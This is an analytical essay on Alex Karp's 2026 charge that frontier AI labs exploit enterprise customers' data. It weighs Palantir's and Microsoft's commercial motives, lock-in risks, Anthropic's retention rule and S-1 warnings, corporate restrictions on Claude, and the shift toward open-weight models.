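Palantir also sells the labs' models. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced that US intelligence and defence agencies would get access to Claude through Palantir's software, and Palantir became the Pentagon's main channel to Claude. By July 2026 relations had worsened, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy* described a growing rift between Palantir and Anthropic as Palantir deepened its work for the Pentagon. So when Karp asked on television whether Silicon Valley should control the military's models, he was talking partly about Claude, which Palantir had delivered to the Pentagon.

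Karp can attack his suppliers because Palantir gets paid whichever model the customer chooses. It also does better when models are cheap and easy to replace. Suppose a manufacturer will pay $10 million a year for a working system. If the only suitable model costs $3 million, at most $7 million is left for Palantir. If an open-weight model does the job for $500,000 in computing, up to $9.5 million is left. Palantir therefore gains from good open models even if OpenAI and Anthropic take nothing from their customers.

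Palantir stands to lose business when customers go straight to a lab and let the lab's engineers build the whole system, and Karp's accusation targets that arrangement. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond Karp's word, but it doesn't make the accusation false, and a rival may know more about a competitor's faults than anyone else.

Nvidia has an interest too. Every company that runs its own model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them.

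### Dependence on Palantir

The main objection to the remedy is that customers would depend on Palantir instead of a lab. In a largely enthusiastic review of the product for theCUBE Research, Amit Eyal Govrin noted that only the model is open. AIP, Foundry, Apollo and the ontology software all belong to Palantir. Govrin concluded that a customer could not copy the layer that coordinates everything and run it without Palantir. He runs a consultancy that helps companies build AI systems they own, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

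The software vendor Stardog takes the objection further in *Data Sovereignty* (2026), arguing that a company can own all its data and still rely on a proprietary platform for its permissions, workflows and business definitions. The insurer would rely on Palantir's platform for its fraud rule, once Palantir's engineers had written the rule into the ontology. Even the fine-tuned weights would lose some of their value elsewhere, because the model would have learned to request actions that exist only in the insurer's Palantir system.

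On the August call, CX Today reports, Karp replied that Palantir already lets customers switch models and that they should avoid depending on a single provider. Being able to switch is valuable because a company can change models when a lab raises its prices, and can keep working if a model disappears from the market, as some did in 2026. But Karp's reply doesn't address dependence on Palantir itself, since a customer that replaces Claude with Nemotron inside Palantir's software is still a Palantir customer.

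The cost of leaving determines how much a supplier can overcharge. Ignoring interest, a customer should stay as long as

Palantir's annual price − a rival's annual price < cost of leaving / years of use

If rebuilding the ontology elsewhere would cost $6 million and the insurer plans three years ahead, Palantir can charge up to $2 million a year more than an equally good rival before the insurer would save money by switching. Changing the model might cost $150,000 in testing, so on the same assumptions a lab could charge only $50,000 a year more than an equally good rival, one-fortieth of what Palantir could add.

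The worry has some history. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that the New York Police Department, which was replacing Palantir's software, was in a dispute with the company over getting its analysis out in a usable form. In 2023, NHS England awarded a consortium led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million to build a data platform for the health service. International Policy Digest accepts that Palantir is not allowed to commercialise NHS data or train AI models on it, but argues that whether the NHS could leave without severe disruption is more important.

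The NHS terms suggest that Palantir will agree to a ban on training, much as the labs do. Other customers' protections depend on the contracts they sign. Palantir's *Privacy and Governance Whitepaper* (2024) covers data retention, deletion and limits on data use, but it is not a contract. A careful customer would want a written promise from Palantir to export the ontology's rules and links, as well as the raw data, in a format other software can read.

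A customer would also want to know what happens to its usage records. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on the August call that the reasoning traces, metadata and usage information a company generates with AI are "probably more valuable than just the data in my enterprise". He was warning about the labs, but Palantir's software generates the same kind of records. In an air-gapped installation, they stay with the customer. When Palantir hosts the software, the customer has to ask Palantir whether it keeps the data and what it does with it, as Karp wanted to ask the labs. Nobody seems to have shown that Palantir has used one company's know-how to help another.

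Two other dependencies remain even if Palantir behaves perfectly. theCUBE Research points out that the system runs entirely on Nvidia's chips, so a customer that owns its weights still depends on a single company for hardware. Customers outside the United States also depend on a supplier subject to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. If a German ministry ran the software on its own isolated machines and held its own keys, Palantir would have little to hand over, but the ministry would still need Palantir for updates and repairs.

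## How the labs, commentators and corporate customers responded

OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Karp directly in the ten days after his interview, and their later statements dealt mostly with customers' complaints about stored data. Many commentators shared his worry but distrusted his motives. Several large companies limited how their staff could use Anthropic's best model, though Anthropic's sales kept growing fast.

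### What the labs said

Neither lab had responded directly by 11 July, according to Tim Higgins's Wall Street Journal column, *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*. An unnamed insider at one of the labs told Higgins, "We would be fools reacting to Karpian theatrics," and said Karp "does well talking his own book", meaning promoting what he already owns. Karp may be doing so, but that doesn't answer his questions about data.

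The labs may have stayed silent for ordinary reasons. A reply would have drawn more attention to the interview, and both labs had already published policies against training on business data. Anthropic had also filed to go public a month earlier, and American securities rules limit what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Those rules can't fully explain Anthropic's silence, because Dario Amodei discussed data retention on CNBC in August.

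Amodei answered Karp in late July, but about open AI models rather than customers' data. Four weeks after Karp's accusation, OpenAI had signed a letter on open models alongside Palantir and Nvidia. Anthropic had not signed, and Karp criticised its position. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026). He also disputed the claim that giving more people access to AI necessarily helps defenders most. The dispute was relevant to Karp's remedy because a company can run an open-weight model only if someone can legally publish one.

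The labs were clearer about data in September. Anthropic said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and OpenAI repeated that it doesn't train on such data by default. Both acknowledged collecting metadata on how customers use their products. OpenAI said it used this metadata "to better understand how our services are used", and Anthropic said its metadata was aggregated and anonymised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) adds that the labs use the metadata to improve their products.

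The labs denied the most serious part of the accusation, which was about training, and accepted a milder part. Their statements about training don't rule out using those records to plan products that compete with their customers' products.

Anthropic also softened its 30-day rule, which probably mattered more to customers than anything it said. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from companies, though the headline wrongly included Mythos. Karp deserves little credit for the change, because companies began complaining when the rule was introduced, three weeks before he went on television. Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule.

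### Warnings to investors

Anthropic had to be more careful in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions in such a filing, so companies list unlikely risks as well as likely ones. A warning in one is not an admission that something has happened.

Page 49 of Anthropic's S-1 filing covers the trouble over Fable's data retention, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who follows the AI industry closely. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a weak third quarter, partly because of this trouble. His other reasons were that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and possibly that customers use less AI in summer.

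Anthropic also warned investors that its dispute with the Department of War could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company had refused to agree to the government using its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

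This makes customers' behaviour harder to interpret. A defence contractor that asks Anthropic for new guarantees may be worried about its trade secrets, its government contracts, or both.

### Satya Nadella's argument

Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most prominent executive to agree with Karp. He set out his view in a June essay on what he called the "frontier ecosystem" and repeated it in talks and interviews in July. Higgins remarked that nobody accused Nadella of having a meltdown.

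Nadella pointed out that a general model has little information about any particular company. To get useful answers, the company has to include details of how it operates, as the insurer does when it sends its warehouse guide with every application. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," Nadella said in July, as Forlini reports. He meant that customers spend money and also have to reveal proprietary knowledge, which he considered more valuable than the money.

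Nadella's argument is weakest where it treats revealing knowledge as paying with it. A company shows its accounts to an auditor every year and doesn't normally lose them. The insurer makes Nadella's second payment only if the lab keeps something from the guide and benefits from it. If the lab stores nothing and keeps to a contract that bars training, it should gain almost nothing beyond whatever it learns from usage records.

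Nadella has a better point about what a company learns while using a model. Suppose the insurer's underwriters correct the model 5,000 times in a year. If those corrections are scattered through old chats in a lab's app, the insurer can't do much with them. But if its software saves each application with the model's answer and the underwriter's correction, the insurer has 5,000 examples for testing its next model, whoever makes it. It might also use them for training, although the labs' clauses against competing models could restrict that. The insurer would benefit from this record even if every lab were honest.

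He went further at Stanford University, where he doubted that a company that is "just a consumer of a foundation model" could keep its value, let alone create more. A foundation model is a general-purpose model like those the labs sell. His claim seems wrong if taken literally, because businesses buy electricity and accounting software that their rivals can buy too, and some still do much better than others. The warning applies mainly to a company whose edge lies in something the model can do itself. If Claude learned to price warehouse insurance as well as the insurer's underwriters, the insurer would lose its advantage even if it had kept its guide private.

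Microsoft has some conflicting interests in this argument. It is a large investor in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and sells both labs' models through its cloud. It also has its own models and, according to Higgins, is struggling to stay at the forefront of a technology that threatens its software business. Reuters reported in September that The Information had found Microsoft using fears about data to sell isolated cloud environments and its own AI.

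A customer that took Nadella's advice might therefore move more of its data to Microsoft, which already stores many companies' email and documents. The customer could still benefit if Microsoft offered better terms, but it would depend just as much on its supplier's promises.

### Commentators who partly agreed

Higgins thought Karp had exposed a real question about whether the companies that use AI or the labs that build it will capture the value it creates. He also pointed out that Karp has a product to sell and had admitted it. Karp told CNBC that he was not angry: "This is the voice of American business that is being channeled through me."

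The only critics the column quotes besides Karp are Nadella, David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg called some labs' prices "very extreme" in the same week that Meta introduced a paid tier for its own model. Each of these critics runs or invests in businesses that compete with the labs. No chief executive of a bank, manufacturer or hospital complains on the record. Karp would say they are afraid to, but the column is still better evidence of what the labs' rivals think than of what "every angry CEO" thinks.

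A commentary on TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, called Karp's point a "tendentious sales pitch" but described its core as "more than defensible". Many people seem to have reacted similarly, accepting that a company should be careful about what it gives a supplier without accepting that the supplier was stealing.

Paul Roetzer, who runs the AI education company SmarterX, was less shocked by the labs' conduct. He said on his podcast that large companies such as Apple and Meta have always watched what sells and then bought the seller or launched a rival product. He also recalled Sam Altman warning two years earlier that OpenAI would "steamroll" start-ups whose products didn't improve whenever its models did. SmarterX concludes that the labs are not hiding the plan.

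Roetzer's examples weaken the charge of deceit, at least against OpenAI. They do less to defend Anthropic in its dispute with Figma, which was about what Anthropic told a partner shortly before a particular launch. Even start-ups that hear the warning still have to buy their models from a supplier.

Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, used the term "data communism" in SiliconANGLE's *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI* (2026) for a world in which every firm has access to the same intelligence, including what used to be other firms' private knowledge. He contrasted it with "data capitalism", in which a company and its partners keep their advantage to themselves. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls what he calls the system of intelligence, the software that captures a company's unwritten knowledge and governs what its AI may do. Palantir's ontology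 is a product of this kind.

The labels make one side sound much more attractive than the other, and "data communism" covers two different situations. Other insurers could catch up with the best one because a lab secretly trained a model on that insurer's claims, or because the lab paid retired investigators to teach the model. Only the first would breach the contract, so a company that is losing its competitive edge can't conclude from that alone that somebody took it.

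Vellante put less weight than Karp on the choice between open and closed models. He quoted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Palantir's partner in the sovereign AI product, as saying the future is "proprietary *and* open".

### The case for the labs

Jeremy Kahn wrote the fullest published defence of the labs, arguing in a Fortune article that charging by the token is normal. Others have defended the labs on different grounds.

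Some security specialists thought Anthropic was right to store data. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, apparently a copy of the company's June announcement, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Fermin Serna of Databricks wrote that his company strongly supported the new safeguards. Stripe's security chief argued that using models for defence becomes more important as they get better at finding security flaws, and praised Anthropic's openness about how it handles data.

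These customers have secrets of their own, and a payments company has good reason to fear the attackers that the logs are meant to reveal. But Databricks also sells access to Claude through its own platform, and Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish. The endorsements show that informed customers could accept the rule, but not how many did.

Vellante described another defence, from one of two camps in the industry, which expects the frontier labs to dominate because they have more computing power, do research faster and can spread their costs over more users. If that is right, a company that avoids the labs to protect its know-how may lose more from using a worse model than it would have lost by sharing. The other camp replies that the labs lack the trust and the knowledge of business processes needed for the most valuable work. Both could be right about different jobs. Model quality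 probably matters most for writing software, while the company's own rules matter more for approving an insurance claim.

The labs also have a financial reason to keep their word. Companies that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year brought Anthropic $26.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies. Suppose Anthropic secretly trained on their data, with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, and half of that revenue would leave if it came out. The expected loss is

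0.05 × 0.5 × $26.1 billion ≈ $650 million a year

Hiring 10,000 experts for 200 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $300 million, less than it would cost to steal their knowledge.

The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If that chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to about $130 million, and theft starts to look financially worthwhile. Outsiders have few ways to detect secret training, so 1 per cent isn't an absurd guess. But a lab would need many employees to carry it out, and any of them could tell a journalist or a regulator. This gives customers some reassurance, but it can't replace an audit.

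Anthropic's pricing is more direct evidence against Karp's later claim, made in October, that the labs discount tokens to get at customers' IP. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* had reported in September that Anthropic was taking a hard line on discounts once customers used up the tokens they had bought. A lab that wanted data more than money would presumably be generous with discounts at that point, because its heaviest users send it the most data. Both labs do give some discounts, and OpenAI was more flexible, but competition for customers is enough to explain that.

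### Restrictions at large companies

The best evidence that customers acted on their fears is a report The Information published on 14 September, which relied partly on unnamed sources. None of the companies involved immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. The Taiwanese article *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車！限制Claude碰敏感業務 Palantir、國防巨頭也出手* (黃, 2026) describes Nvidia's policy in more detail, and Wallstreetcn adds the case of an American utility.

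| Company | Reported restriction | Does it sell an alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Uses Fable for open-source software and other less sensitive work, and its own Nemotron for tasks such as monitoring its supply chain | Yes, Nemotron and the chips that run it |
| Palantir | Wants an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it offers Fable through its software | Yes, with Nvidia |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Bars staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work | It sells related services, but no frontier model |
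| A large US utility | Cancelled plans to test Fable on core power infrastructure | No |

Nvidia and Palantir had a commercial interest in the accusation because they were jointly selling a solution to the problem it described. Nvidia would lose little by its choice, which would also advertise Nemotron. But it had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it had a reason not to damage the company. The utility is the most persuasive case because it had nothing to sell, though the only details come from a second-hand account that doesn't name it.

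All four restrictions are partial. Nvidia divided its work by sensitivity and restricted only the more sensitive part. A restriction also does not show that the company thinks theft is likely. Suppose a leak of Nvidia's supply plans would cost it $500 million, and it puts the chance of one at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $500,000, so switching to Nemotron is sensible if it does the monitoring nearly as well.

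Palantir and the utility complained about reliability as much as privacy, and both asked for a promise that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic's September offer of zero data retention on Fable was only temporary, and the June rule had already overridden an arrangement that some customers thought was settled.

Wallstreetcn also wrote that companies grew more nervous when they saw how much Anthropic could search. In one assessment of how its models behaved, Anthropic scanned about 481 million interactions. It published such work to show that it took safety seriously, but readers with trade secrets to protect noticed the scale of the search. The scan shows that Anthropic could examine that many records, but it doesn't show that anyone there searched them for business ideas.

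At least one organisation avoided Fable 5 for a reason unrelated to commercial advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its private questions. A test loses much of its value if its questions could end up in training data, so even an accidental leak would seriously harm the foundation.

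### The turn to open models

Some companies also began looking for suppliers outside the frontier labs. The day after Karp's interview, Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that he had identified a real trend, with American companies turning to cheaper Chinese models while the Trump administration blocked access to some of the best American ones.

That trend had begun before Karp spoke, and much of it was about cost. On 2 June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, calling the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential". An AI consultant had told Axios that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A bill that large gives a company reason to switch even if it trusts the lab.

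The way a company uses a Chinese model can suggest its motive. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, it gets a lower price and more privacy. If it sends its prompts to a Chinese developer's API, it saves money but hands its data to another supplier, under a different legal system. Figures that combine the two uses can't show how many companies switched to protect their know-how.

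By October, data had become a bigger part of the discussion. Forlini quotes a consultant, anonymous because his firm works closely with Anthropic, who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's retention rule. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the cybersecurity firm Optiv, called the risk of an AI model training on company data unacceptable. Brooke Hopkins, founder of the voice AI company Coval, said her company was talking a lot about data sovereignty.

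Gregory described running one's own model as "trading control for responsibility", because the company has to find staff to maintain and secure the system. Forlini's sources support the view that many companies were considering open models, but they don't show how many moved important work to them.

### Whether customers left

There seems to be no public count of companies that stopped using OpenAI or Anthropic because of fears about data. Sales figures are a poor substitute, since they also depend on price and model quality, but they rule out a mass departure from Anthropic.

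Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Karp's interview. Mowshowitz still thought this disappointing by the company's standards. Palantir's revenue grew more slowly over the same period, by about 21 per cent, from $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion.

Sacra gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as approximately 900 per cent. The usual definition is

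net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue from the same customers

At 900 per cent, a group of customers that spent $1 million a year ago now spends $9 million. But the measure can hide departures. Suppose the group had ten customers that each spent $100,000. If three left and the other seven raised their spending to about $1.29 million each, the total would still be $9 million. So Anthropic could in principle have lost 30 per cent of its older customers and reported the same figure.

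The largest accounts deserve a closer look, because big companies have the most know-how to protect. The top five customers provided about 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but only 21 per cent in the third quarter. Revenue for the nine months was probably around $33 billion, which gives these rough figures:

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
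| Anthropic's revenue | About $16.5 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Share from the top five | About 29% | 21% |
| Revenue from the top five, per quarter | About $2.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |

The top five customers were still spending more than before, but other customers' spending grew faster. This fits the reports that Meta and Microsoft were trying to reduce their staff's use of Claude, but it would also fit Anthropic winning more customers. The five may not have been the same companies in both periods.

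Some of the customers Anthropic lost or failed to win probably went to OpenAI. In April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. By the autumn, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, which had a strong new model, more flexible discounts and a promise to keep offering zero data retention. Companies that switched to OpenAI may have had real fears about their data, but they were still sending their prompts to a frontier lab.
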